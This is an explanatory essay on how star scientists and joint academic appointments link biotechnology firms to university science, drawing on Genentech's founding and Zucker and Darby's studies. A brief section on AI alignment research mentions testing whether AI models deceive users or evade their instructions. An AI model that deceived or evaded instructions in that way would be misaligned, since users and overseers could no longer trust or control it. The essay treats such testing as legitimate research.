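# Star Scientists and Joint Academic Appointments as Bridges Between Firms and Science

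## Star scientists and the ways a professor can be tied to a firm

Herbert Boyer was a professor of biochemistry and biophysics at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) when he and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. Boyer kept his university post while he helped run the company. Genentech's *Our Founders* lists him as a vice president from 1976 to 1990; at the founding he was also teaching microbiology and directing UCSF's graduate program in genetics. Firms working near a scientific frontier often get new knowledge this way, through a particular professor who works with or for them.

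Boyer brought a practical method of making recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford University worked it out between 1972 and 1974. Boyer's laboratory had an enzyme that cut DNA at one particular sequence and left ends that would stick to other pieces cut in the same way. Cohen studied plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Bacteria that carried a foreign gene in a plasmid could make the protein the gene codes for, such as human insulin, at a time when drug makers still extracted insulin from pig pancreases. The work needed both laboratories at once, and Boyer recalls in Gitschier's *Wonderful Life* (2009) that Cohen's technician, who lived in San Francisco, carried the DNA back and forth between them.

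Genentech's first work on insulin took place inside the university. By mid-1976 the venture capital firm Kleiner-Perkins had invested $100,000, and according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, that money paid for work in Boyer's laboratory. In September 1978 the company's scientists and their collaborators produced insulin in bacteria. On October 14, 1980, Genentech sold a million shares to the public at $35 each, and they closed that day at $71.25. Drug companies had long made money from biology, but the former UCSF chancellor J. Michael Bishop says in UCSF's *Biotech's Birthplace* (2025) that it was new for an academic "to be so intimately involved".

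### Unequal output and the definition of a star

A firm looking for such a professor has few to choose from, because a small share of scientists produce a large share of the science. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted publications per author and concluded that the number of authors with *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number with one. By that rule, for every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price added the rule of thumb that half of the papers in a field come from a group of authors equal in number to the square root of the total, so in a field of 10,000 authors, about 100 would write half of the papers. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) reports both rules but calls Lotka's too simple on its own, since one person's output rises and falls over time and differs by subject.

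Later counts also show that a minority of scientists produce most of the work. In physics, the most productive fifth of authors account for about 80% of the output, according to *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013). Citations are just as lopsided. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) used Google Scholar figures for eight universities, excluding scientists with fewer than 500 citations and counting only citations beyond each scientist's first 500. At Cambridge, the top 10% of the remaining scientists drew about 65% of these citations and the lower half less than 4%; at Princeton, the figures were 69% and under 3%. These are career totals, so some of the gap reflects age, and citations measure the attention a paper got rather than how much its author produced.

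In the main studies of biotechnology, "star" is a technical term. *Commercializing Knowledge* (Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, 2001) defines a star as a scientist who by early 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or had written at least 20 articles reporting any. The definition covers 327 people worldwide. They published almost 22 times as many articles as the average scientist in their field, according to Grabmeier's *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows*. Lynne Zucker, a sociologist, and Marilynn Brewer, a psychologist, began collecting data on elite bioscientists in 1988, and the economist Michael Darby joined them in 1992. They used GenBank, a database of genetic sequences and the articles that reported them.

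A genetic-sequence discovery meant working out the order of the chemical units in a stretch of DNA, which was slow, skilled work in the 1980s. The count stops in early 1990 because sequencing machines then made the work routine, and a high number would have reflected access to a machine as much as ability. GenBank took in sequences from any country and in any language, so the definition of a star does not favor Americans. Zucker and Darby (1998) acknowledge in *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* that it gives people in genetic engineering an advantage over other biologists, but they add that most of the commercial uses lay in genetic engineering. Prizes, reputation and business sense do not count. The researchers do not disclose who the 327 stars are because of restrictions on research with human subjects, so a reader cannot tell whether Boyer is among them.

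### The range of ties

Boyer's tie to Genentech was close, and most firms have weaker ties to professors. The list below runs roughly from the weakest tie to the strongest. The entries describe the usual American pattern, though terms vary by contract and university.

| Tie | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who usually owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the professor's papers | The university and its funders | The professor | Anyone may use what is in print, unless a patent covers it |
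| Sponsoring research | The firm, through a contract with the university | The professor, within an agreed plan | The university, often with an option for the firm to license it |
| Consulting | The firm, on top of the university salary | The firm sets the question | The firm |
| Advisory board seat | The firm, in fees or shares | The firm's managers, who can ignore the advice | The firm |
| Coauthorship | Each employer pays its own people | The professor and the firm's scientists together | Each inventor's employer, unless the two sides agree otherwise |
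| Joint appointment | Both employers, each for its share of the time | Each employer, in its share of the time | Whichever employer the contract names |
| Academic leave | The firm, as a rule | The firm | The firm |
| Founding a firm | Investors, and the university if the founder stays | The founder, with managers and investors | The new firm; the university keeps what came out of its own laboratory |
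| Full move | The firm | The firm | The firm |

Firms can read published science for free, but they may have to pay to use it. Cohen and Boyer published their method in 1973, but Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and companies that used the method later took licenses. Sponsoring research brings a firm closer to unpublished work. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes how pharmaceutical companies funded recombinant DNA research in university laboratories in the 1970s with the aim of developing products.

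Consultants and advisers sell a firm their judgment but keep their own laboratories out of its work. Genzyme, another early biotechnology company, had a long-term contract with BioInformation Associates, a firm owned by eight professors, seven from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one from Harvard. Yi writes that Cohen was reluctant to take part in a venture that might damage his credibility, and so chose a looser tie, serving only as a scientific adviser to Cetus, a company in Berkeley. Zucker and colleagues report that almost every scientist in a top management post at the firms they studied had held it since the company's founding, long before there was a share prospectus. They use this to argue against the view that a board seat mostly serves to put a famous name in the prospectus. Their argument is reasonable for managers but weaker for advisers who came to a few meetings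 a year.

Researchers use coauthorship to trace ties between stars and firms because it leaves a public record. They call a paper "linked" when a star based outside the firm wrote it with at least one of the firm's employees, and "affiliated" when the star gives the firm as his or her own address. In interviews, scientists generally agreed that such papers meant that the coauthors had worked together at the laboratory bench. Jeff Armstrong, one of the researchers, telephoned a random sample of linked stars in California in 1994 and found that most also had a significant shareholding or a founder's interest in the firm, and that exclusivity agreements were typical. Coauthorship can also miss a tie completely. Boyer made it a policy never to publish a genetic-sequence discovery as a Genentech employee or with one, so a count of such papers would show no connection between the company and its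 founder.

People tend to fight over ownership. When Stanford prepared its patent application, its attorney asked the other coauthors of Cohen and Boyer's papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Two of them, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Morrow, the first author of one of the papers, asked why he did not count as an inventor of the method. Ownership rules can also determine where the work takes place. Zucker and Darby found that American stars frequently did their joint research in the firm's laboratory to secure the property rights. In Japan, professors at national universities could not start companies on the side but could generally patent in their own names, and firms sent employees to work in the university.

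A professor with a joint appointment joins the firm's staff part-time and usually sees internal work that a consultant would not. Many of the academics in the biotechnology data had a similar arrangement, holding a professorship at a university and heading a laboratory at a firm. A professor on academic leave works at the firm for a period, often full time, and keeps the right to return to the university. A professor who moves permanently gives up that right. Edward Penhoet, formerly of the biochemistry department at the University of California, Berkeley, helped found Chiron and became its president and chief executive.

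The order of the list is only approximate, because time, money and control do not always go together. A consultant with a large block of shares may have more at stake than a colleague on a year's leave who receives only a salary. Some founders leave their universities, while others visit the firm once a month. One person can also have several ties at once. Boyer was a founder and officer of Genentech and headed the university laboratory where the company was spending its investors' money.

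### Why a firm needs scientists of its own

These ties do a firm little good if nobody inside it understands the science. Zucker and colleagues compare a scientific specialty to a small local market, in which only people with similar background knowledge can understand a new result and use it. Economists call a firm's ability to do this its absorptive capacity, and it depends largely on staff who do research themselves. These researchers can tell which new papers matter to the company, repeat an experiment and find out why it fails in their own lab. They can also work with the professor, which is important when the know-how is tacit, meaning nobody has yet written it down well enough for others to use. Genentech needed such people even for work it contracted out. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, specialists in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital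 in Southern California, to build an artificial insulin gene under contract. Genentech's scientists then worked with them to put the gene into a plasmid and get bacteria to produce the protein.

### Alignment research and the companies that build AI

Questions about professors' ties to firms have come up again in artificial intelligence, and they take a particular form in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to check whether they do. Some alignment researchers work on training, for instance by using people's judgments of a model's answers to change how it behaves. Others test whether a model will deceive its users or evade its instructions, or examine its internal computations to learn how it arrives at an answer. Universities do some of this work, but much of it happens at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic,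 OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies have the newest models first, the computing power to experiment on them, and details of their training that outsiders seldom see. An alignment researcher at a university may therefore need access to a company, whereas in 1976 the company had to go to a university for the crucial discovery. A professor with a post at an AI company may learn as much there as he or she teaches.

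### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether such ties help firms, whether they help science, and how much they compromise a professor's independence. Genentech's success does not prove that they help firms, since a company that can attract a leading professor may have been promising anyway. Company money and colleagues may make a professor more productive, or the professor may publish less and drift toward problems that suit the company. Concerns about independence arose early at UCSF, where the founding of Genentech helped to strain Boyer's close collaboration with his colleague Howard Goodman, whose laboratory was also trying to clone the insulin gene. Yi quotes another UCSF scientist, the microbiologist David Martin, complaining in 1977 that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations". In AI alignment there is a further worry, because a professor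 on an AI company's payroll may also be one of the few people outside its full-time staff who could judge whether its systems are safe.

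## Why firms need the discovering scientist in person

Cohen and Boyer published their method in 1973, but a drug company whose staff had read the paper still might not have been able to repeat the work. Zucker and Darby, working with several coauthors from the early 1990s on, traced the value of star scientists to this gap between reading about a technique and being able to use it.

### Why new know-how stays unwritten

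A discovery that adds a little to an established field is easy to pass on through a lecture or textbook, because the discoverer can describe it with terms, formulas and machines that other scientists already use. Fewer of these are available for a breakthrough. Zucker and colleagues argue that knowledge is more tacit the further it lies from what people knew before, so at first only one person or a small team may have it. Complex work also stays tacit for longer. Their example is a surgeon who finds internal bleeding during an operation and has to decide whether and how to depart from the textbook, which cannot cover every case. Similarly, biologists patenting new cell lines could not write down exactly how to create the organism again, so they deposited a sample, which the public could obtain once the patent expired.

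Turning know-how into instructions takes work, so someone needs a reason to do it. Until people know what a discovery is worth, demand for instructions is too low to justify writing them. If the discovery turns out to be worth little, able scientists have better uses for their time. If it is worth a lot, the few people who could write the instructions could instead use the method to make the next discovery. Zucker and colleagues conclude that the average discovery is never codified, and that for valuable discoveries the delay before codification, or codification lag, tends to grow with the discovery's value.

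The claim that codification lags behind discovery is more plausible than the claim that the lag grows with a method's value. More people want to learn a valuable method, which raises the reward for producing a handbook, a course or a machine. The lag will grow only if the return to further research rises faster than that reward. This is plausible for gene cloning in the 1970s, when each new sequence could make a scientist's name. But people other than the discoverers can codify a method, as instrument makers eventually did by automating sequencing. Zucker and colleagues mostly infer the lag from who worked with whom, rather than measuring it directly.

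### What the holders can charge for

Economists often treat information as a public good, which any number of people can use at no extra cost once it exists. If so, inventors need patents to make money from it. But a new laboratory technique can have some protection without a patent, called natural excludability, because few people know it and outsiders cannot easily learn it. In the 1970s, a company might need a license to use gene splicing, but it also needed someone who could perform the technique.

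Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994), in *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, distinguish this kind of knowledge from ordinary training. A person who spends years mastering a profession can expect pay that roughly makes up for the cost, but the first people to master gene splicing could earn far more than their learning had cost them. They compare these gains to lottery winnings, since nobody could have known beforehand which line of research would prove valuable. Some scientists took the gain in money and others in faster academic careers.

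Scientists also chose to keep things to themselves, so "natural" is partly the wrong word. In the early years of gene splicing, they seldom wrote with coauthors from other institutions, but they did so more often as the know-how lost value. *Collaboration Structure and Information Dilemmas in Biotechnology* (1996) reports that two coauthors were more likely to come from the same organization when both were stars, both worked in top departments, or both worked in a firm. In areas where more coauthor pairs came from the same organization, new collaborators entered the field more slowly. When Zucker and Darby asked one scientist about delaying papers to allow for patents, the scientist replied that holding back a breakthrough was "hardly unknown" in universities.

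Breschi and Lissoni (2001), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Innovation Systems*, take this objection further, arguing that scientists can use tacitness deliberately to exclude others. People who share a specialist background can communicate over long distances, even in print, in terms that a neighbor outside the group cannot follow. The reason a method stays tacit matters to a firm. If a professor is merely declining to explain it, one clear paper could end the firm's advantage at once, but if the method is hard to put into words, even a generous professor can teach it to only a few people at a time.

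### Learning at the bench

Such teaching happens mostly during laboratory work. A newcomer joins the team, watches how the others run an experiment, tries it and gets corrected when it fails. A firm that employs some of the team acquires the know-how in the same way. Besides the discoverer, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (1994), in *Intellectual Capital and the Firm*, count as a source of this know-how anyone who has learned the method by working with people who already knew it.

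Zucker and colleagues support this with publication records from GenBank. Among scientists appearing there for the first time, 81% had written the paper with someone who had already published a sequence. Excluding single-author papers, newcomers also wrote exclusively with other newcomers 36% less often than established authors wrote exclusively with one another. The pattern fits an apprenticeship, but it would be more convincing if compared with the same figure for a field with well-codified methods. Most new authors in any laboratory science are probably students or junior staff, who list the head of the laboratory as a coauthor whether or not the work involves unwritten know-how.

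Not everyone who wrote a paper with a star learned the technique. Scientists in the field told the researchers that a shared paper might not show mastery, so the researchers set a stricter test of three or more articles within three years. Of 3,983 coauthors of stars who first published in the United States, only 498 ever passed the test there. Hands-on teaching is slow even when the teachers are willing. If two people knew a method and everyone who knew it trained one more person each year, 64 people would know it after five years and about 2,000 after ten.

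### Free spillovers or paid exchange

Biotechnology firms tend to start up near universities with strong bioscience, and economists offer two explanations. The first is knowledge spillover. Professors give seminars and talk to people they know, so employees of nearby firms hear of a discovery before their distant rivals do and pay nothing for it. The second is that firms pay particular professors to work with them. A professor who keeps a university laboratory can more easily work at the bench of a nearby firm, so firms would cluster near universities even without spillovers.

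Much of the evidence for spillovers fits either explanation. In 1989 Adam Jaffe found that American states whose universities did more research in a technical area also produced more patents in it, after allowing for companies' own research and the state's population. Breschi and Lissoni object that a state is too large for chance meetings to explain the result, and that areas as broad as "electronics, optics, and nuclear technology" group together people with little to teach one another. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1992), by Jaffe and two colleagues, compared the locations of patents with those of the patents they cited. Citations trace ideas more closely than state totals do, but they do not record whether anyone paid for the knowledge.

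Zucker and Darby favor payment as the explanation. The scientists they interviewed knew what their discoveries were worth and used them to start firms or to bargain with existing ones. Armstrong's telephone survey supports this more directly, since most of the linked stars he reached had a stake in the firm and had typically agreed not to do the same work for a competitor. Zucker and colleagues call these professors "vertically integrated" into the firm, as if the company had bought one of its suppliers. A paper that looked like an ordinary university-company collaboration could therefore come from a professor who owned part of the company.

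Armstrong surveyed only people who already worked with firms, so he could not find out how much other firms had learned for free. Firms can also give scientists shares for reasons other than laboratory skill, such as a name that impresses investors. Zucker and colleagues therefore also rely on a comparison of firms, in which nearby stars with no tie to a firm brought it no consistent benefit.

Japanese firms sent employees to work in university laboratories, and those employees took what they learned back to wherever the firm was. Japan therefore helps to separate the effect of collaboration from that of closeness. Zucker and Darby found that such collaborations helped Japanese firms about as much as American ones, but that the benefits were much less local. Local gossip cannot easily explain this finding, although the finding does not prove that the professors were selling their knowledge.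 In *Defacto and Deeded Intellectual Property* (Zucker and Darby, 2014), they accept that some academic knowledge does reach firms for free, through articles and patent disclosures. A firm can read these anywhere, so they give it little reason to locate near a university.

Some evidence against the payment account comes from the same research project. In *Social Networks, Learning, and Flexibility*, Liebeskind, Oliver and colleagues (1994) studied two highly successful biotechnology firms and found that they got their scientific knowledge mainly from their own staff and from large networks of outside collaborators, most of them at universities. These collaborations relied on trust and shared norms rather than prices or legal contracts. Market deals were insignificant by comparison. These findings can be consistent with Armstrong's survey, since a firm can give shares to a few stars while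 its staff work informally with many other academics. But they suggest that a firm gets much of its outside science through favors, which depend on having staff whom professors want to work with.

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*, a later study of 9,483 elite academic life scientists, tested whether knowledge stays behind when a scientist moves to a new institution. It tracked citations to papers and patents from before the move. Scientists at the old location kept citing the papers in their own articles almost as much as before, but citations involving patents declined there, especially those from one patent to another. Other researchers could apparently manage with the published work, while local inventors depended more on having the scientist nearby. This supports Zucker and Darby on commercial use, but much less on science in general.

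### Which scientists join firms, and when

A professor with valuable know-how may still prefer to stay in the university. In *Labor Mobility from Academe to Commerce*, Zucker, Darby and Torero (1997) treat this as a wage decision, in which a scientist joins a firm once an offer exceeds the lowest wage he or she would accept. They then measure how long stars stayed in universities before working with or for a firm.

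Stars with more citations moved to firms sooner, as did those who worked more on human genetics, which was closer to medicine and so to a product. Having more biotechnology firms nearby and more coauthors outside one's own institution also shortened the wait, since both make an offer more likely. Stars also moved sooner when others nearby had already joined firms and become more productive. The researchers take this to mean that seeing a colleague's science benefit makes a professor willing to accept a lower offer. The only factor that delayed the move was the number of top universities nearby, which could make competing offers.

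The effect of colleagues is the hardest of these to interpret. Stars who live near one another may all be responding to the same event, such as a new technique that makes them both more productive and more attractive to firms. Their behavior would then look like imitation even if they had not influenced one another.

When the researchers separated scientists who took full-time jobs at firms from those who worked with firms part-time, only scientific quality clearly mattered for both groups. The other influences were clear only for the part-time group. There may have been too few full-time moves to detect them, but the difference suggests that local conditions matter most to professors who intend to keep their posts. Most seem to want to keep them, as senior academics rarely take executive jobs in private companies, according to *The Wandering Scholars* (2025).

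### How the advantage fades

A star's know-how loses its special value as other people learn it. Zucker and Darby, in *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, estimate that the most productive bioscientists had extraordinary scientific and financial value for about 10 to 15 years after 1973. By the end of the 1980s, sequencing a gene was no longer enough for a doctoral dissertation at a major university. By then, a firm could hire a recent graduate for work that had once required a professor with a share in the company.

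Zucker and Darby attribute the stars' value to scarce know-how combined with a talent for using it. Training spreads the know-how but not a gift for choosing good problems, so a star with that gift should remain valuable after the technique becomes routine, and may be the first to master the next one. In 1994 Zucker and colleagues left open whether know-how or talent mattered more for where and when firms started. If it was mostly talent, firms would want such people in any period, and tacit knowledge would explain less of their value.

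### When the mechanism should work elsewhere

The argument should apply in other fields that meet the same three conditions. The knowledge must be scarce, because otherwise a firm could hire someone else who has it at an ordinary wage. Codification must be slow compared with the time a firm needs to build on the discovery, or rivals could catch up by reading. And the discovery must be valuable enough to justify the professor's time and the firm's cost of developing a product. Where the science is routine, firms usually hire competent scientists cheaply, and this can be the right choice.

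These conditions tend to undermine one another. High value draws more people into a field, and a method becomes less scarce as more people learn it, so the advantage should be temporary even where it is large. An inventor's involvement also does not prove that the conditions hold. *The Wandering Scholars* cites survey work by Jensen and Thursby (2001), who found that most university inventions are at an early stage when disclosed and often need the inventor's help before they can be used commercially. This is also true outside biotechnology, but some of these inventions may just need more work of a familiar kind.

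It would count against the mechanism if firms that only read the literature did as well as similar firms with a star at the bench, or if newcomers mastered a method from published instructions without ever working with someone who knew it. It would also count against it if professors who only lent a firm their names helped it as much as those who did research with its staff. Finally, if stars kept their whole premium after every graduate program taught their technique, the firms were probably paying for talent or reputation all along.

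## What the biotechnology data show about firms tied to star scientists

If know-how travels mainly with people, biotechnology firms should have started where the stars were working, and firms that worked with stars should have done better than nearby firms that did not. Zucker, Darby and their coauthors tested both predictions by matching the stars' articles to data on firms, much of which they collected by hand from printed industry directories.

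### Where and when firms started

Zucker and colleagues divided the United States into 183 economic areas, each roughly a city and its outer suburbs. They counted the biotechnology firms that started in each area every year from 1976 through 1989, including biotechnology units that existing companies set up. New companies made up 74% of the total. The 1994 draft of the study, which counted 337 stars instead of the later 327, used the scientists active in each area between 1976 and 1980 to predict how many firms it would have at the start of 1990. Areas with more active stars had more firms, even after the researchers controlled for top-rated university departments, federally funded bioscience faculty, venture capital firms, employment and average earnings.

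Strong departments and federal funding also predicted firms independently of the stars. The researchers had expected this because some biotechnology work did not require gene splicing and so did not depend on the stars. The stars' coauthors had a negative effect, which the researchers attributed to stars spending time training people instead of starting companies. The sign of this effect changed from one model to another, so the result should be treated with caution.

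The researchers found that each additional venture capital firm in an area was associated with about 1.4% more biotechnology firms when they did not account for the science. To their surprise, areas with more venture capital firms had fewer biotechnology firms once they did. Investors may have had their offices near the same universities as the star scientists, which would weaken earlier writers' argument that local investors largely determined where the industry grew. The number of venture capital firms is also a poor measure of how much money they invested.

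Year by year, each additional star in an area added less than the one before. After 1985 the stars' effect virtually disappeared and their coauthors' effect grew, perhaps because the coauthors supplied staff for new firms. The know-how should have been becoming less scarce at roughly that time.

The founding study measured only whether stars were nearby, so it could not distinguish paid work with stars from free spillovers. To do that, the researchers had to compare firms in the same area.

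### California firms with and without ties

In California, firms near universities with prolific stars had more products in development. Zucker and Darby report that this advantage came entirely from the firms that had written articles with those stars. In *Geographically Localized Knowledge*, Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (1998) report that, for an average firm, five articles co-written by academic stars and the firm's scientists were associated with about 860 more employees, five more products in development and 3.5 more products on sale.

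An earlier paper by Zucker and Darby has different figures. In that paper, nine such articles were associated with about three more products in development, one more on the market and 1,550 more employees. Both papers' figures work out to about 172 more employees per article, but the 1998 figures give one more product in development per article, while the earlier ones give one for every three articles. Nine articles should not bring fewer products than five, so the two papers must have used different models or starting points. Both found that firms with ties did better, but neither is a good guide to how many products one more article would bring.

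### Patents across the United States

The 2002 study by Zucker and colleagues extended the work to 342 firms across the country, followed from 1976 to 1991, with 3,152 observations that each cover one firm in one year. About three quarters of the firms were new companies, and just under half used recombinant DNA. By 1991 the average firm had 2.7 biotechnology patents, though one had 120.

Patent counts are whole numbers and many firms have none, so an ordinary straight-line regression fits them badly. The researchers used a Poisson regression instead. This gives each firm an expected number of patents and treats the actual number as chance variation around it. A firm with an expected count of one, for example, would have no patents 37% of the time, one patent 37% of the time, and two or more the rest of the time. The expected count depends on the firm's characteristics:

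expected patents = exp(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as the number of linked articles, and each *b* is a coefficient the researchers estimate from the data. "exp" means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Because the terms are added inside the power, each characteristic multiplies the expected count by its own factor. If a coefficient is zero, that factor is one and the expected count doesn't change.

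The coefficient on linked articles, those that a star based outside the firm wrote with its employees, is 0.0872. One more linked article is therefore associated with about 1.09 times as many patents (exp(0.0872)), and five more with about 1.55 times as many (exp(0.436)). For a new company in its eighth year of biotechnology that uses recombinant DNA and has no venture capital, no stars nearby and no linked articles, the model predicts about 1.4 patents. It predicts about 2.2 with five linked articles and about 8.2 with 20, the most that any firm had.

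Five linked articles was far above the average of 0.19 per firm-year. By 1990 all 342 firms together had about 96 linked articles, and one firm had 20 of them, so at least three quarters of the firms had none. The estimate of 1.55 therefore rests on a small group of unusual companies. The patent and article counts are also running totals, so the 3,152 firm-years contain much less information than 3,152 independent observations would.

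Firms that wrote with stars also tended to write with many other professors, and some of the factor of 1.55 may reflect that other work. To check this, the researchers added a count of articles that a firm's employees wrote with anyone at 112 leading American universities, which the Institute for Scientific Information had selected by federal research funding. The coefficient on linked articles then fell to 0.0237, and the coefficient on the new count was 0.0099. Nearly all linked articles appear in both counts, so five more of them are associated with exp(5 × (0.0237 + 0.0099)), or about 1.18, times as many patents. Five more articles with non-star professors are associated with about 1.05 times as many.

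A star article was still associated with more patents than an ordinary university collaboration was, but by much less than the 1.55 suggests. The 1.18 may be slightly low, because the model separately accounts for the average number of citations to a firm's university papers, which star papers may have raised. The drop was smaller when the researchers weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it. Five linked articles were then associated with a citation-weighted total 1.57 times as high in the simpler model and 1.32 times as high in the fuller one. Stars may therefore have mattered more for important patents than for the number of patents.

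In the simpler model, by comparison, firms that used recombinant DNA had about 3.4 times as many patents as similar firms that did not. Five linked articles were associated with about the same increase in patents as $14.5 million of venture capital in 1984 dollars. Venture capital received to date averaged $2.4 million across firm-years. Adding the science measures barely changed the venture capital coefficient, so the researchers infer that venture capitalists in the 1980s gave little weight to scientific depth when choosing firms.

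### Stars on the payroll and stars next door

An affiliated article, on which the star gives the firm as his or her own address, has a coefficient of only 0.0037. Five affiliated articles are associated with about 2% more patents, compared with 55% for five linked articles. This difference may not mean that a firm gains more from a professor who stays at the university than from one who joins its staff.

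These data are little help in estimating the value of employing a star, as opposed to working with one. All 342 firms together had about 171 affiliated articles (those by stars the firm employed) by 1990, and a single firm had 139 of them. If each had counted for as much as a linked article (one by an outside star working with the firm's scientists), the model would have predicted about 180,000 times as many patents for that firm as for a similar firm with none. The coefficient on affiliated articles therefore had to be tiny to fit that one firm. In the fuller model it turns negative, which Zucker and colleagues attribute to the special circumstances of one or two firms.

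The coefficient for articles by stars in the same area who had no tie to the firm is 0.0001, no larger than its margin of error. The average firm-year had 120 such articles, so even if the estimate were accurate, they would add only about 1% to the firm's patents. This is the main national evidence that firms gained from working with stars rather than from being near them.

The evidence for other outcomes is mixed. Compared with a firm that had no such stars nearby, a firm with the average number of these articles around it had about 24% more human therapies and vaccines in development and 28% more employees, but 15% fewer products on the market. Zucker and colleagues take this mix of positive and negative results to mean that there is no real effect. That is reasonable for products on the market, where a harmful effect of nearby science would be hard to explain. But the positive result for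 therapies in development is statistically clear and barely changes when the researchers add university collaborations to the analysis. Location may therefore benefit early drug research, even if the benefit does not show up in patents.

### Products and employees

Data on products and jobs were expensive to collect from old directories, so the researchers had only one observation of each per firm. They counted products as of 1990 and employees as of 1994. Employee counts, unlike patent and product counts, were rarely zero, so the researchers used an ordinary regression on their logarithm. One company employed 110,400 people, about half the total for the 233 firms that reported a figure.

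The table gives the factor by which five linked articles multiply each outcome. In the right-hand column, as in the patent example, each article also counts as a university collaboration.

| Outcome | Star measures only | University collaborations added |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, yearly data | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Patents weighted by citations, yearly data | 1.57 | 1.32 |
| All products in development | 1.62 | 1.03 |
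| All products on the market | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| Human therapies and vaccines in development | 1.65 | 0.96 |
| Human therapies and vaccines on the market | 1.71 | 1.27 |
| Employees | 1.82 | 1.09 |

In the model with only the star measures, firms with linked articles did better on every outcome. Adding university collaborations almost eliminates the advantage in employees and products in development but increases it for products on the market. Such swings are common when two measures are closely correlated, a problem called multicollinearity. Few firms had many of one kind of article and few of the other, so small differences between companies can shift the estimated advantage from one measure to the other.

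The patent results follow the same pattern when the researchers use only one observation per firm. Five linked articles are then associated with 0.95 times as many patents in the fuller model, compared with 1.18 times in the yearly data. The smaller sample, rather than anything particular to products or jobs, therefore explains the weaker results. The case that stars bring an extra benefit beyond that of other professors rests mostly on the yearly patent data.

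The broader count of university collaborations predicted success about as well as the star measures. It predicted patents slightly better, while the star measures were better at predicting products on the market. This supports the claim that firms gain from research with professors. It weakens the case that success depended on a few hundred people, since firms that worked with able professors outside the list of 327 also tended to do well.

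### The most successful companies and the stock market

Success in the industry was as concentrated as scientific output. The top tenth of firms had 43% of the patents, 64% of the human therapies and vaccines in development and 82% of those on the market. Zucker and colleagues found that seven of the ten biotechnology companies with the highest market value in 1994 had linked articles, and nine had coauthored articles with professors at the 112 universities. In an earlier summary, Zucker and Darby reported that nine of the ten most successful new firms had linked articles by 1985, but that summary covers only new firms, so its ten may be different.

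ALZA was the exception. It had no linked articles or university collaborations in the data, and its prospectus listed no star and no professor from the 112 universities. The company started in 1968, before genetic engineering, and specialized in delivering drugs to the body rather than discovering new ones. Its success fits the argument that stars matter most where the science is new, but also shows that a firm could reach the top of the industry without them.

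A stock market listing is another measure of success, because new investors have to decide what a company is worth. Most research on listings covers only firms that listed, but Darby and Zucker (2002), in *Going Public When You Can in Biotechnology*, followed nearly all the privately held biotechnology firms that started up through 1989. A firm's chance of listing in a given year rose with the strength of its science, which they measured by its use of recombinant DNA, its patents, and the articles that stars wrote as or with its employees. They also accounted for how well biotechnology shares had recently done and how many rounds of venture capital the firm had received.

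The same factors were associated with raising more money at the listing, and the science counted for more in the amount raised. An earlier version of the study, by Darby, Zucker and Welch, found that firms with ties to stars were also younger when they listed. Darby and Zucker write that scientist-entrepreneurs saw a listing as something between selling a proven innovation and winning a lottery. They add that every firm that listed tried to look like the next Genentech, but only those with strong science attracted large investments.

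Venture capitalists, by contrast, seem to have paid little attention to scientific depth. By the time a firm listed, investors could see its patents and papers as well as the names of its scientists. The listing results therefore show that investors valued the science, but they don't show that investors were right to value it. Because the analysis accounts for patents separately, the estimated effect of star articles excludes any help that stars gave a firm in winning patents.

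### Large drug companies

Most of the firms in the national data were new, and an established drug company might use outside scientists differently. Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, studied how pharmaceutical companies drew on publicly funded science. They measured a firm's "connectedness" by the articles its scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. Their measure includes ordinary academics and government scientists as well as stars, so it is closer to the broad count of university collaborations than to the count of linked articles.

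The companies prepared to use outside science by doing their own basic research and rewarding staff who published, but only some also kept extensive connections with the wider scientific community. Cockburn and Henderson found that connectedness was correlated with how a firm organized its research internally, which makes it harder to credit the outside partners alone. A company with many academic coauthors may also have better scientists, more freedom to publish and managers who understand research, any of which could help it discover drugs. The same problem applies to a biotechnology firm with several linked articles.

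### Japan, Europe and semiconductors

Zucker and Darby repeated the work in Japan, where financial regulations had largely closed off the venture capital and stock listings that funded American startups. Only 5% of Japanese entrants were therefore new companies, and the rest were units of existing firms. Stars were still the main factor in where and when Japanese firms entered biotechnology, but they mattered significantly less than in the United States, and the existing local economy mattered more. Ties to stars seemed to help firms about as much as in America, though the researchers lacked Japanese data on employment growth and used patents instead.

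In *Star Scientists, Institutions, and the Entry of Japanese Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker and Darby offer several explanations for the weaker effect on entry. Japan is compact, so a firm does not have to be close to a star to work with one. Japanese universities and research funding also worked differently, scientists had less reason to become entrepreneurs, and companies faced a different risk of lawsuits. They leave open how much each factor mattered, but find that membership in a *keiretsu*, a group of allied Japanese companies, made no significant difference to entry.

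Zucker and Darby (2007) report in *Virtuous circles in science and commerce* that about 35% of stars in the United States and Japan became involved with firms, compared with 7% in Europe. In their earlier summary, they suggest that Europe relied too much on national research institutes, some of which had rules that kept scientists away from business. Across countries, the larger the share of stars who worked in institutes, the smaller the share with ties to firms. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between firms, because it covers only a handful of countries, which differ in many other ways.

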